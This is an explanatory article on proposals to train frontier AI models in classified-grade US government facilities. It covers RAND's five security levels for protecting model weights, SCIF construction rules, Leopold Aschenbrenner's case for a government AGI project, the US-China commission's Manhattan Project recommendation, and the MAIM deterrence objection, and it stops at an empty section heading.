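# Proposals to train frontier AI in classified-grade government facilities

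## What classified-grade isolation of AI training would involve

Since 2024, several American authors and official bodies have proposed that the United States train its most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems under the protection it gives to state secrets. They believe that the commercial AI companies, or labs, cannot keep Chinese intelligence services out. Classified-grade isolation means the full set of protections they propose, which includes an air gap (no network connection between the computers and the outside world), guarded premises, staff with security clearances, and hardware vetted for tampering. Most of the proposers want it as part of a national project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do any intellectual work that people do.

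### What there is to steal

An AI language model begins as a large set of random numbers. During training, thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months, processing text and other data and adjusting the numbers to improve the model's predictions. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. A frontier training run is one that produces a model among the most capable of its time. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. Much of the vocabulary of this debate comes from that report.

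Training produces a file of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. To run it, a thief needs enough computing power and the model's basic design, which the weights may themselves reveal, but not the training data or a training cluster. RAND put the running cost in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The owner's monitoring and usage limits do not apply to the copy. Weights can also leak without espionage. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, three security researchers, describe how a model from the French company Mistral leaked in January 2024, reportedly through an employee of a firm with which Mistral had shared it.

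The other target is algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to bring a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. That is a gain of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8 times, per year from better methods alone. A rival who steals the methods gets the gain without doing the research. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its further training. Someone who had stolen it before publication would not have gained a working model, but could have improved every model they trained from then on. The thief still needs chips, data and engineers to use a stolen method, which is a bigger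 obstacle for a criminal gang than for a state with its own AI industry.

Model weights and secrets about the methods that produced them leak by different routes, so a defence built for one does not protect the other. A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, so nobody can memorise them, and a lab can keep the copies on a few servers, cap the rate at which data leaves those machines, or disconnect them altogether. These measures do not stop a researcher from taking secrets to a new employer or revealing them in conversation. Experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted pointed out that the attention mechanism, the central idea of the transformer design behind modern language models, was compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Equally, staff discretion does not protect a server with an unpatched flaw. Stolen weights can also reveal a few of the methods that produced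 them, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat weight security as a minimum and add the measures for secrets to it.

### The SCIF and the clearance

The US government classifies secrets by level, with Top Secret the highest. It further restricts some intelligence, called Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), by dividing it into compartments, each open only to people who need it. According to a training presentation from the Society of American Military Engineers (SAME, 2024), ordinary Secret and Top Secret material can stay in a general secure area, but SCI requires a facility built to its own standard, called a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF). That standard is Intelligence Community Directive 705, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2010), under which agencies may process, store, use or discuss SCI only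 in an accredited SCIF.

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) sets out the building rules for SCIFs. The suggested standard wall is three layers of gypsum board on metal or wooden studs, with sound-absorbing fill between them. The builder adds steel mesh or plywood if staff keep SCI outside safes and no outer ring of security surrounds the room. A vault has eight inches of reinforced concrete. Floors and ceilings must match the walls, the single main door has a high-security combination lock, windows do not open, and most large ducts have steel bars or grilles. Someone outside may faintly hear loud speech from inside but should not be able to make out the words. A response force must arrive within 15 minutes of an alarm, or within five if SCI is in open storage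 without an outer ring of security. These rules are more mundane than the common picture of a SCIF, as in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), which has thick concrete walls, armed guards and sometimes an underground site.

Entry depends either on a cleared person who recognises each face or on an automatic system that checks two of three things: a badge, a PIN and a biometric such as a fingerprint. The system may wrongly admit at most one unauthorised person in ten thousand. Phones, cameras, USB drives and fitness trackers generally stay outside, though the rules allow approved exceptions. The ban has some justification, since RAND cites a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

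A room that meets all of these rules is not a SCIF until the government accredits it. The head of an intelligence agency, or a delegate, approves the design before construction and the facility before use, and can waive a requirement when the mission demands it. According to the Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026), the Director of National Intelligence ordered in January 2025 that every SCIF in the country meet Directive 705 by the end of 2028. In May 2026 the government withdrew the upgrade plans that went with the order. The 2021 specifications still apply, but *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission*, a briefing by the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield, reports that a revision is coming and that existing facilities will not be exempt, so a secure AI site built to the current specifications would have to meet the revised ones too.

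Data can also leak through a facility's walls. Working electronics give off radio waves, sounds and vibrations, and an eavesdropper with the right equipment can sometimes reconstruct the data from them. The government calls both this problem and the measures against it TEMPEST. A US Air Force manual on the Whole Building Design Guide lists shielding, filters on cables, and minimum distances between wires that carry classified and unclassified signals. It also notes that the motion sensor in a smartphone can pick up what someone types nearby. Not every SCIF has metal shielding. A TEMPEST specialist reviews each plan and recommends countermeasures where the risk calls for them. At an AI site, the worry would be that power use or stray emissions reveal the model's design.

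Security clearances address the risk from people inside the facility, which physical barriers do little to reduce. For a Top Secret clearance, investigators check a person's criminal and financial records and may interview friends and family. The process can take months or years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Intelligence Community Directive 704* (2008) adds a further eligibility test for access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI). An agency must then nominate the person and formally brief them into particular compartments, so someone with a TS/SCI clearance sees only some of what is in the building. In May 2026, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA, 2026) stopped periodically reinvestigating contractors' cleared staff and now relies on continuous vetting.

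At the strictest level that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, nobody may belong to two of the top compartments at once. They concede that this is particularly hard in AI, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

### Four measures that can come apart

"Putting AI in a SCIF" involves at least four decisions, each of which can be made without the others, though proposals often treat them as one.

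- **An air-gapped cluster.** The training computers have no outside connection, so data comes in and results go out under physical control. A private lab could do this in its own building, with its own guards and no cleared staff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include air-gapped networks in the fourth of their five levels for protecting secrets, and cleared personnel only in the fifth.
- **Researchers working inside a SCIF.** Volkov and colleagues suggest SCIFs in AI hubs and universities as reading rooms, where outside auditors could examine a private lab's model in full without carrying it away. The lab would keep its ownership, and its training cluster could stay online.
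- **Government guarding of the site.** A company could lease land on a military base and run an ordinary internet-connected data centre there, with soldiers at the gate and uncleared engineers logging in from home.
- **Government ownership.** Washington could buy every share in a lab and leave its networks, offices and guards as they were. The lab would be a state company and exactly as easy to rob as before.

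Each of these measures, except the last, addresses a different threat. An air gap makes remote hacking much harder, though RAND lists digital entry into air-gapped networks among its 38 ways to steal weights. An air gap also does little to stop an employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service. Ownership stops no attack by itself, so those who want it on security grounds need a further argument, such as that only an owner could impose the other measures.

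The number of people who would have to work inside a secure facility depends on whether a proposal aims to protect only model weights or also the research. Sella Nevo, lead author of the 2024 RAND report, told AI Frontiers that putting a whole organisation in a SCIF is "very, very far from what's actually being suggested", because most work at a lab does not require direct read access to the full weights. This argument is reasonable for weights but much weaker for algorithmic secrets, whose protection would affect most of a lab. At the highest level of protection described in Nevo's later work with Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, all work on the protected methods takes place in approved secure locations, remote work ends, researchers accept limits on travel, and some may have to live on site.

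Isolation protects a model better during training than during use. A lab that sells access to its model has to let outside queries reach the model, and Nevo said in 2025 that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure nobody could extract its weights.

### The five security levels

A room qualifies as a SCIF if it meets the specification. RAND instead defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the kind of attacker each should defeat.

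| Level | Attacker it should stop | Upper limit of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, with state support |
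| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion, with infrastructure built up over decades |

The assurances become weaker towards the bottom of the table. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. SL5 is the level closest to classified-grade isolation. It requires weights to be kept on a completely isolated network, except where customers are using the model, along with supervised access for everyone, hardware from the lab itself or an extremely reliable source, eight independent layers of defence, and protection equivalent to TS/SCI. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and that labs would probably need help from the national security agencies to reach it. Several groups are now working towards SL5, including Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues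 (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, and a task force at the Institute for Security and Technology.

The upper levels rest on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed. Some of RAND's interviewees thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked about shielding, soundproofing and compartmented facilities, the measures that distinguish a SCIF from a well-run corporate data centre. Some participants from ordinary cybersecurity questioned whether these were necessary or worth the money, but most of those from the intelligence world considered them essential.

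Anyone who proposes classified-grade training therefore takes a position, stated or not, on three questions. How much money and time will isolation take, and how much will it slow research? Can the US government build, staff and secure such a site? Must the state own the labs, or can it get the same protection while they stay private?

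## Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 case for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the most widely read argument for moving AI research into government facilities. He worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than their human supervisors, until OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a blog review of his forecasts, he says the dismissal came after he shared a memo about security with the company's board. OpenAI has not commented publicly on the specifics. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that predicted AGI by about 2027. Two of its chapters make the case for a government project. "Lock Down the Labs" covers espionage, and "The Project" covers the programme he expected the US government to set up.

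### The argument step by step

Put together, the two chapters come to four premises and a conclusion.

1. AGI is probably a few years away, and the superintelligence that follows (AI much smarter than people) will decide which country has the strongest military.
2. Once China's leaders grasp this, stealing it will become their intelligence services' top priority.
3. No private company can withstand a top-priority operation by a major state.
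4. Only a government has the legal powers and the expertise to do so.
5. Therefore the US government will take charge of AGI development, in some form, by 2027 or 2028.

The premises, if true, show that the United States needs a government project, but not that it will get one. To argue that it will, Aschenbrenner claims that governments ignore a threat for a long time and then do a great deal at once. He recalls that almost nobody took Covid seriously in early March 2020, yet within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. The atomic bomb project took longer to start. After Einstein's letter to the president in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi got $6,000 for his research, and the government did not launch a full-scale effort until December 1941.

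Aschenbrenner estimates when AGI will arrive by "counting OOMs", or orders of magnitude, each a tenfold increase in effective computing power. In the calculation set out in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, bigger training runs add half an OOM a year and better algorithms add another half. Further gains come from "unhobbling", meaning techniques such as letting a model reason step by step. By 2027, these gains would put models about five OOMs, or 100,000 times, beyond GPT-4. Aschenbrenner expects such models to be able to do AI research. Millions of copies could then make a decade's progress in a year, which he calls an intelligence explosion.

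The same calculation gives a value for algorithmic secrets. Half an OOM of algorithmic progress a year is a factor of about three, close to the 2.8 that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report for the years up to 2023. Two years of unpublished American methods would therefore be equivalent to having ten times as much computing power, and four years to a hundred times, which is the range Aschenbrenner gives. He thinks export controls on Nvidia's chips raise Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold, so on those numbers a leak of one year's methods would cancel out the controls.

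Aschenbrenner wanted the labs' algorithmic secrets protected at once and model weights protected by the time AGI arrived. He conceded that stealing GPT-4 would not have helped China much. But he thought labs were already working out the methods for AGI in 2024, and that the hardware and data centres needed to protect its weights would take years to develop. He worried most that China would steal a model able to do AI research just before the intelligence explosion. China could then run copies of it and catch up, and an American lead of one or two years might shrink to a month or two. Neither country would then have time to make its systems safe.

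To support his claim about espionage, Aschenbrenner notes that states and lesser attackers have already broken into iPhones using only a phone number, got inside an air-gapped atomic weapons programme, and inserted malicious code into software that large technology companies use. All this happened before any intelligence service had made AI its first priority. In 2024 he thought that China's leaders did not yet believe in AGI, and that American labs therefore had some time, provided their security improved faster than China's efforts grew.

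Aschenbrenner described the AI labs' security as far from adequate. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets with almost no background checks, and that researchers talked about their work at San Francisco parties. Google DeepMind, which he considered perhaps the best protected lab, rated itself at level 0 on a scale of 0 to 4. He believed that AI labs could guard against ordinary industrial espionage about as well as quantitative trading firms, which keep their secrets even though an employee could give away a firm's whole advantage in an hour's conversation. But he argued that no company could withstand an all-out effort by a state, because only a government can subject employees to intense vetting, threaten them with prison for leaking, guard the data centres, and draw on what its own spies know about breaking in.

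### The measures he asks for

Aschenbrenner admits that he has no security clearance and cannot give a full specification. His list is nevertheless the most complete early statement of what classified-grade isolation would mean for a lab:

- air-gapped data centres, both for training and for inference (the running of finished models)
- physical security like that of the most secure military bases, with fortifications, surveillance, cleared staff and a response team on site
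- all research staff working from a SCIF
- security clearances, extreme vetting, integrity tests, constant monitoring, less freedom to leave, and strict limits on who knows what
- sign-off by several people before anyone runs any code
- advances in hardware encryption, and close scrutiny of the whole hardware supply chain
- few dependencies on outside software, and networks that meet the requirements for TS/SCI material
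- continual test attacks by the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, or a similar body

He recommends RAND's report on model weights as the best public source, but he goes further than RAND, partly by wanting every researcher to work in a SCIF to protect the methods as well as the weights. Even so, he thinks only dozens of people at a lab need the key details of any one breakthrough, and he expects a core team of a few hundred to move to a secure site, compared with the thousands who had access in 2024.

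Aschenbrenner's list also requires an air gap for inference and, unlike SL5, makes no exception for models that customers are using. He expects the inference clusters to be larger than the training clusters and to run the automated researchers, so a thief could steal the weights there. But a lab that could not sell its best model because of the air gap would lose much of the income that pays for the next one. In *The Project*, he expects Congress to provide trillions of dollars, and he expects civilian uses of superintelligence to come after the dangerous period. He compares this to Boeing, which built bombers with the military before it used the technology in the 707 airliner.

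Aschenbrenner's only figure for how much a government project would reduce the risk of theft comes from an unnamed "high-level security expert working in the field". The expert estimated that even after a private crash programme, China could probably still steal the weights of an AGI if that were its first priority, and that getting the probability down to single digits would take, "more or less", a government project. This is the most important estimate in the chapter and the hardest to assess, because Aschenbrenner gives no method, no period over which the theft might happen, and no description of the government project the expert had in mind. The estimate also covers only weights, although he considered algorithmic secrets the more urgent problem.

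RAND's judgement that labs would probably need the national security agencies' help to reach SL5 is weaker than Aschenbrenner's claim that they need a government project. The NSA could, for example, test a private company's network without a national project. Aschenbrenner writes in the same passage both that labs need "government help" and that they need a project.

### Why the labs underinvest

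Aschenbrenner thinks the labs know about the problem. When he raised security with people there, he says, they agreed and smirked that of course they would all end up in a bunker. He blames what he calls a tragedy of the commons. A lab that accepted security rules which slowed its research by, in his example, 10% would fall behind American competitors that had not, whereas if China steals the methods, the whole country loses. So each lab does too little, although the country would gain if they all did more. Even a careful lab may not be able to protect itself if its competitors know the same methods, because a thief can steal them from whichever lab guards them worst.

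The commons problem explains well why the labs' security was poor, but it calls for a rule that binds everyone, which is much less than a government project. Countries can protect fish stocks with quotas, without a state fishing fleet. Aschenbrenner answers that regulation might be enough if AI developed slowly, but that during an intelligence explosion the situation will change every week and officials will have to make decisions more as they would in a war. This answer depends on an intelligence explosion happening, and it does not show that rules would have been useless in the years before one, which is when he wanted the labs to start.

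He also argues for starting early because he thinks the US government will eventually demand strict security, and that a lab that has tightened its rules gradually will lose less time than one that must make all the changes at once. This argument does not depend on competition between the labs.

### Forecast or recommendation

Aschenbrenner writes that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive". He argues that the government will step in whether or not anyone likes it, and that only the project's timing and quality remain open. This need not mean literal nationalization, he says. He expects something like the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture between the large cloud companies, the AI labs and the government. The labs would merge more or less voluntarily. He points out that no private company may possess a finished nuclear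 weapon, so by comparison his project would leave a great deal in private hands.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* describes Aschenbrenner's proposal as the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history. That goes beyond what he wrote, though the difference may be small in practice. If the state decides where researchers work, whom they may talk to and when they may leave, their employer's shareholders have little left to control. The closest established term for such an arrangement is "soft nationalization", a gradual rise in government control without a change of ownership.

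Aschenbrenner's claim to be only forecasting is harder to accept, because he also makes recommendations. In the same chapter he calls the project "the only sane" option and says that it had better start early, and in "Lock Down the Labs" he demands an immediate crash programme. He gives reasons besides security for wanting the state in charge, such as the danger of leaving so much power with a chief executive, but says that security alone is in some sense enough. The difference between forecasting and recommending matters because a forecast of what a government will do can be right even if doing it would be foolish.

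### Where the argument is weakest

Two months after the essay appeared, Trent Kannegieter challenged its timeline in *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024), arguing that language models matched patterns in their training data and could not reason about anything new. The best model scored 43% on the ARC abstract puzzles, against a human average of 84%, and GPT-4 never scored above 10% on arithmetic with numbers of five or more digits. He added that models made things up, that high-quality public training data might run out by about 2028, and that surveyed AI researchers did not give even odds of automating work like their own until 2060.

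Most of this evidence is now out of date. Within months OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude 3 Opus had scored 60% when Aschenbrenner wrote; by May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had scored 94.3%. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who now runs the AI Futures Project, told a Senate subcommittee that AIs write almost all the code at companies like Anthropic and OpenAI. He gave about a 50% chance that AIs will automate the whole research process by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). That date is a little later than Aschenbrenner's and decades earlier than the survey's.

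Kannegieter's point about policy has held up better. If leaders believe that a contest for world dominance will be over in three years, he wrote, they can justify nearly anything, including nationalizing labs and shutting out foreign researchers. With ten more years, those measures would be unnecessary, and they would damage the collaboration that safety research needs. This is a serious objection to emergency powers, but a weaker one to starting work on secure data centres, which take years to build and would still be useful if AGI came late.

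Another objection is that predicting a race helps to start one. Political scientists use the term securitisation when someone with authority declares a threat to a community's survival and the audience accepts emergency measures it would otherwise refuse. If American officials believe that whoever first builds superintelligence will dominate everyone else, they have a reason to hurry, and Chinese officials who see them hurrying have a reason to do the same. Aschenbrenner's forecast would then come true partly because he made it, and an agreement between the two countries to slow down would become harder to reach. In a 2023 doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, Nathan Sears found that attempts to treat dangers such as nuclear weapons and climate change as threats to all humanity tended to fail when the great powers saw those dangers as a matter of national survival instead.

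Aschenbrenner expects China to notice AGI whatever anyone writes, and he wants the United States to have a secure lead so that it can use some of that lead to work on safety. It is doubtful, though, that a government that believed it was in a race would ever feel far enough ahead to slow down. The United States kept building the atomic bomb after the German project had failed, and during the Cold War it hurried to close a "missile gap" that did not exist.

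Aschenbrenner found an audience. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, credits him with outsize influence from Silicon Valley to Washington, and Fortune (2026) reports private discussions with technology executives, investors and policymakers. Whether he changed policy is much less clear. The White House put "Winning the Race" on the cover of its AI Action Plan in July 2025, but Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes that it resumed the sale of certain Nvidia chips to China at about the same time. A government that took the race as seriously as Aschenbrenner does would probably not have done that. Talk of a race also has other uses. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that it lets the administration reject any slowing of AI as dangerous, and Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech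 Elites’ Impunity* (2026) argues that it shields the industry from regulation.

He also had money at stake. He launched a hedge fund named after the essay, and by 2025 it controlled over $1.5 billion. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* points out that a national project would benefit investors in electricity and defence companies, and that the disclosure rules for financial analysts do not cover essays. His financial interest is a reason to check his forecasts against other people's, though it does not make him wrong, and he may well have invested in what he already believed.

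Aschenbrenner partly concedes the weakness that matters most for classified-grade isolation, writing that the government "does not have a perfect track record on security". His list of successful espionage includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government, which a foreign service could use to decide whom to recruit. The list also includes an air-gapped weapons programme, which presumably belonged to a state as well. He shows convincingly that the labs were easy to steal from in 2024, but his claim that a government project would be hard to steal from rests mainly on the anonymous estimate and on powers the government already had when the files were stolen.

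His main historical example has a similar gap. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard pressed Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that graphite could work in a reactor. Fermi thought the idea absurd but gave in. The next year in Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite wrongly and had no published result to check against. The German project turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner considers the mistake that doomed it. The example shows that keeping a single result secret can matter a great deal, but Fermi did so voluntarily, more than a year before the government's full-scale effort began.

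The comparison with the bomb has another limit. Building a bomb also required uranium-235 or plutonium-239, which governments could control, whereas anyone can copy a file of weights. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues more broadly that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

### How the forecasts had fared by late 2026

Aschenbrenner deserves credit for giving dates, which allow a check.

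| Forecast | His date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats people with doctorates at raw problem-solving | 2025–26 | Largely true, to judge by science tests such as GPQA Diamond |
| AI agents widely automate software engineering | 2027–28 | Early at the leading labs, where AIs write almost all the code |
| Washington asks whether it needs an AGI Manhattan Project | 2026–27 | Early: a congressional commission recommended one in November 2024 |
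| Key AGI breakthroughs leak to China | mid-2025 to mid-2026 | Unproven |
| The leading labs merge | by 2027–28 | Not so far |
| Congress appropriates trillions for chips and power | by 2027–28 | Not so far |
| Democracies form a coalition to build AGI | by 2027–28 | Not so far |
| The core researchers move to a secure site | late 2026 to 2028 | Not so far |

The date of the commission's recommendation comes from Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found that the political forecasts had produced no merger, no trillions and no coalition by May 2026, and at the end of September Kokotajlo still described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing each other. The blog offers a plausible explanation for why Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts did better, which is that computing power and electricity demand follow fairly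 steady trends, while elections and alliances do not. If so, his success with the technology is a poor reason to trust him about the politics. However, the deadlines for the political forecasts run into 2028, and he always expected the government to move late.

The forecast about leaks is the hardest to judge. Chinese labs came close to the American ones. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which reasoned about as well as OpenAI's o1 and cost far less than leading American labs were spending. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* attributes the Chinese labs' progress to published papers and reverse engineering. If that explanation is right, Aschenbrenner correctly predicted that American labs would lose their lead but was wrong about the cause, and putting every researcher in a SCIF would not have prevented it. However, a successful theft may never become public, so the lack of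 a known one is only weak evidence that none occurred.

He also considered the discovery of Chinese spies inside the labs a likely trigger for the project. Two cases from October 2026 are similar but do not match this scenario. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced charges against an OpenAI employee but did not allege a link to China. Stan (2026), in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*, reported that a China-aligned group had impersonated an Anthropic employee, but the group was targeting AI policy experts' logins.

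State control of the labs has meanwhile become a public issue, for reasons that have little to do with theft. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* traces the public debate to early 2026, when the Department of War (the renamed Defense Department) fell out with Anthropic over military use of its AI. jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* says the department threatened to change Anthropic's terms of service using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. By July, Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) had mocked Republicans for wanting federal ownership stakes in AI companies. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, want public ownership so that AI serves democratic values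 rather than corporate profit. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. Aschenbrenner wrote something close to this about chief executives in 2024.

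## The US-China commission's call for an AGI Manhattan Project, and the objection that it would invite sabotage

Five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) also called for a government AGI project. Congress created the commission in 2000 to report each year on how trade with China affects American national security. Its bipartisan members can recommend laws but not pass them. According to MeriTalk, an AGI programme was the top recommendation of 32 in the commission's report of November 19, 2024.

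### The request to Congress

USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the report's chapter on technology, recommends that Congress create and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners asked for broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and for the money to pay them. Congress usually provides money a year at a time, which is awkward for a company considering a data centre that will take many years to pay off.

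They also wanted the secretary of defense to give a "DX" rating to items the AI industry needs. Under Defense Production Act rules, a supplier must fill DX-rated orders before all others, including ordinary military ones. A chipmaker with too few chips would have to supply the AGI project before its commercial customers. The Pentagon uses the rating sparingly. In 2007, for example, it gave one to the armoured trucks that protected troops in Iraq from roadside bombs.

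The goal was less clear. The commissioners defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, and said these systems would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that matched an ordinary person at everything would meet the first criterion but not the second, so Congress could not have used the definition to determine when the project had succeeded.

The commissioners did not specify where the training should happen, who should guard it, or whether the researchers would need clearances. The closest they came to addressing AI companies' security was a separate recommendation to keep China-based investors off the boards of American technology start-ups and away from the start-ups' inside information. When Axios (2025) asked what the project would involve, the commissioner Michael Kuiken said it "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies" and that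 the commission had left the rest to the executive branch. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had also worked through contracts with industry. They did, but the Manhattan Project's contractors worked under army secrecy, and the commission asked only for the contracts. Its recommendation shows official support for a national AGI project, but not for classified-grade isolation.

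### The evidence for a Chinese race

In *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, Tong reported for Reuters that the commission had stressed public-private partnerships but gave no specific investment strategies. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The chapter contains little to support this claim, since its long analysis of Chinese AI never discusses AGI and the term appears only in the recommendation.

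The commissioners did show that China wants to lead in AI generally. A 2017 government plan set a goal of leading by 2030, state-led investment in the chip industry had passed $150 billion over a decade, and the Chinese military was buying AI for drones and reconnaissance. But they also found the United States ahead in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. By one estimate, Chinese manufacturers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors, and the chairman of the Chinese technology company Alibaba said in April 2024 that Chinese AI firms were at least two years behind. The gap was narrowing in some respects. China's share of the world's elite AI researchers rose from under 3% in 2019 to 12% in 2022, while the American share fell from 65% to 57%.

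Because direct evidence was lacking, Kuiken told his fellow commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to announce that it was further ahead than anyone had thought. DeepSeek's R1 arrived two months after the report and made this advice look sensible. R1 showed that a Chinese company could build a strong model, but it didn't show that the Chinese state had a crash programme for AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as racing along other lines of progress, partly because of limits on the industry and partly because of what Beijing wants from it.

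The chapter is more useful where it describes how American AI reached China. Chinese companies built on models that American companies had published for anyone to download. Some also rented restricted chips through cloud services, as the voice recognition company iFlytek did after the US government blacklisted it. A guarded training site would have stopped neither, because the companies could get the models and use the chips without stealing them.

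### What Congress did with it

Congress did not set up the programme. By February 2025, Axios found legislators mostly occupied with the budget. In December 2025 they put a committee into the annual defence policy law instead. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) describes a panel of senior Pentagon leaders who would study the military implications of AGI. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the panel must assess where AI is heading, what rivals are doing and what the risks are, and report to Congress by January 31, 2027. Later proposals went further into planning, such as a June 2026 amendment for war games about AGI (House Rules Committee, 2026). The committee's task is only to study and report, though it could end up recommending a Manhattan Project.

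### Why a desert compound might invite attack

The best-known objection to the commission's idea came in March 2025 from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a project in which the government would use the Defense Production Act to send AI chips to a compound in the American desert, where top researchers would try to build superintelligence and give the United States a lasting monopoly on it. The compound would be visible to satellites and within reach of missiles. Many of the researchers would have to be Chinese nationals, because so many of the best people in the field are.

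China's leaders would then have reason to fear that the United States could build a superintelligence and use it to dictate terms to China, or lose control of it and endanger everyone, including the Chinese. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that China would try to stop the project before either could happen, and that the United States would do the same to a Chinese project. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

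A state that wanted to stop a rival's project could go up a ladder of measures:

1. Its spies find out what the project is doing and where it is vulnerable.
2. Hackers or recruited insiders secretly tamper with the data, the weights or the chip supply, so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Hackers openly attack the cooling or the power supply.
4. Its armed forces strike the data centres.
5. It threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

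Hendrycks and colleagues expect the lower steps to make missiles unnecessary in most cases. Training runs are hard to predict even without interference, so a lab might mistake sabotage for bad luck. Hendrycks and colleagues also doubt that moving the project underground would protect it. A buried data centre would take several times as long to build, a rival could act during construction, and the site would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers.

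Instead of a race, the paper proposes making this standoff stable and using the time this provides. Each side should know in advance which actions would provoke which response, so that neither mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Governments should improve their ability to disable AI projects by hacking, so that they have an alternative to bombing. Data centres should be far from cities, to protect civilians if there is a strike. This advice is compatible with the paper's objection to a compound in the desert, because it is the attempt at a monopoly that would alarm China. A remote location only makes that attempt easier to see and to hit.

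### The conflict with isolation

MAIM is hard to combine with classified-grade isolation, because sabotage short of an air strike requires access through a network, a supplier or an employee, and isolation is meant to block all three. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missiles, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. If an American project were perfectly isolated, China would have the same fears as before but could act on them only with a missile strike.

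Hendrycks and colleagues still want dangerous models' weights kept away from terrorists and other rogue actors, who might use them to make a biological weapon and whom no threat of retaliation would deter. But they consider it implausible that AI companies could achieve security strong enough to keep out a superpower. Many employees are Chinese nationals whom Beijing could pressure, for instance through relatives at home, and the United States would lose some of its best researchers if it drove them out. On RAND's scale, the security they want is closer to SL3, which should stop criminal gangs and insiders, than to SL5.

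### Would private labs be any safer?

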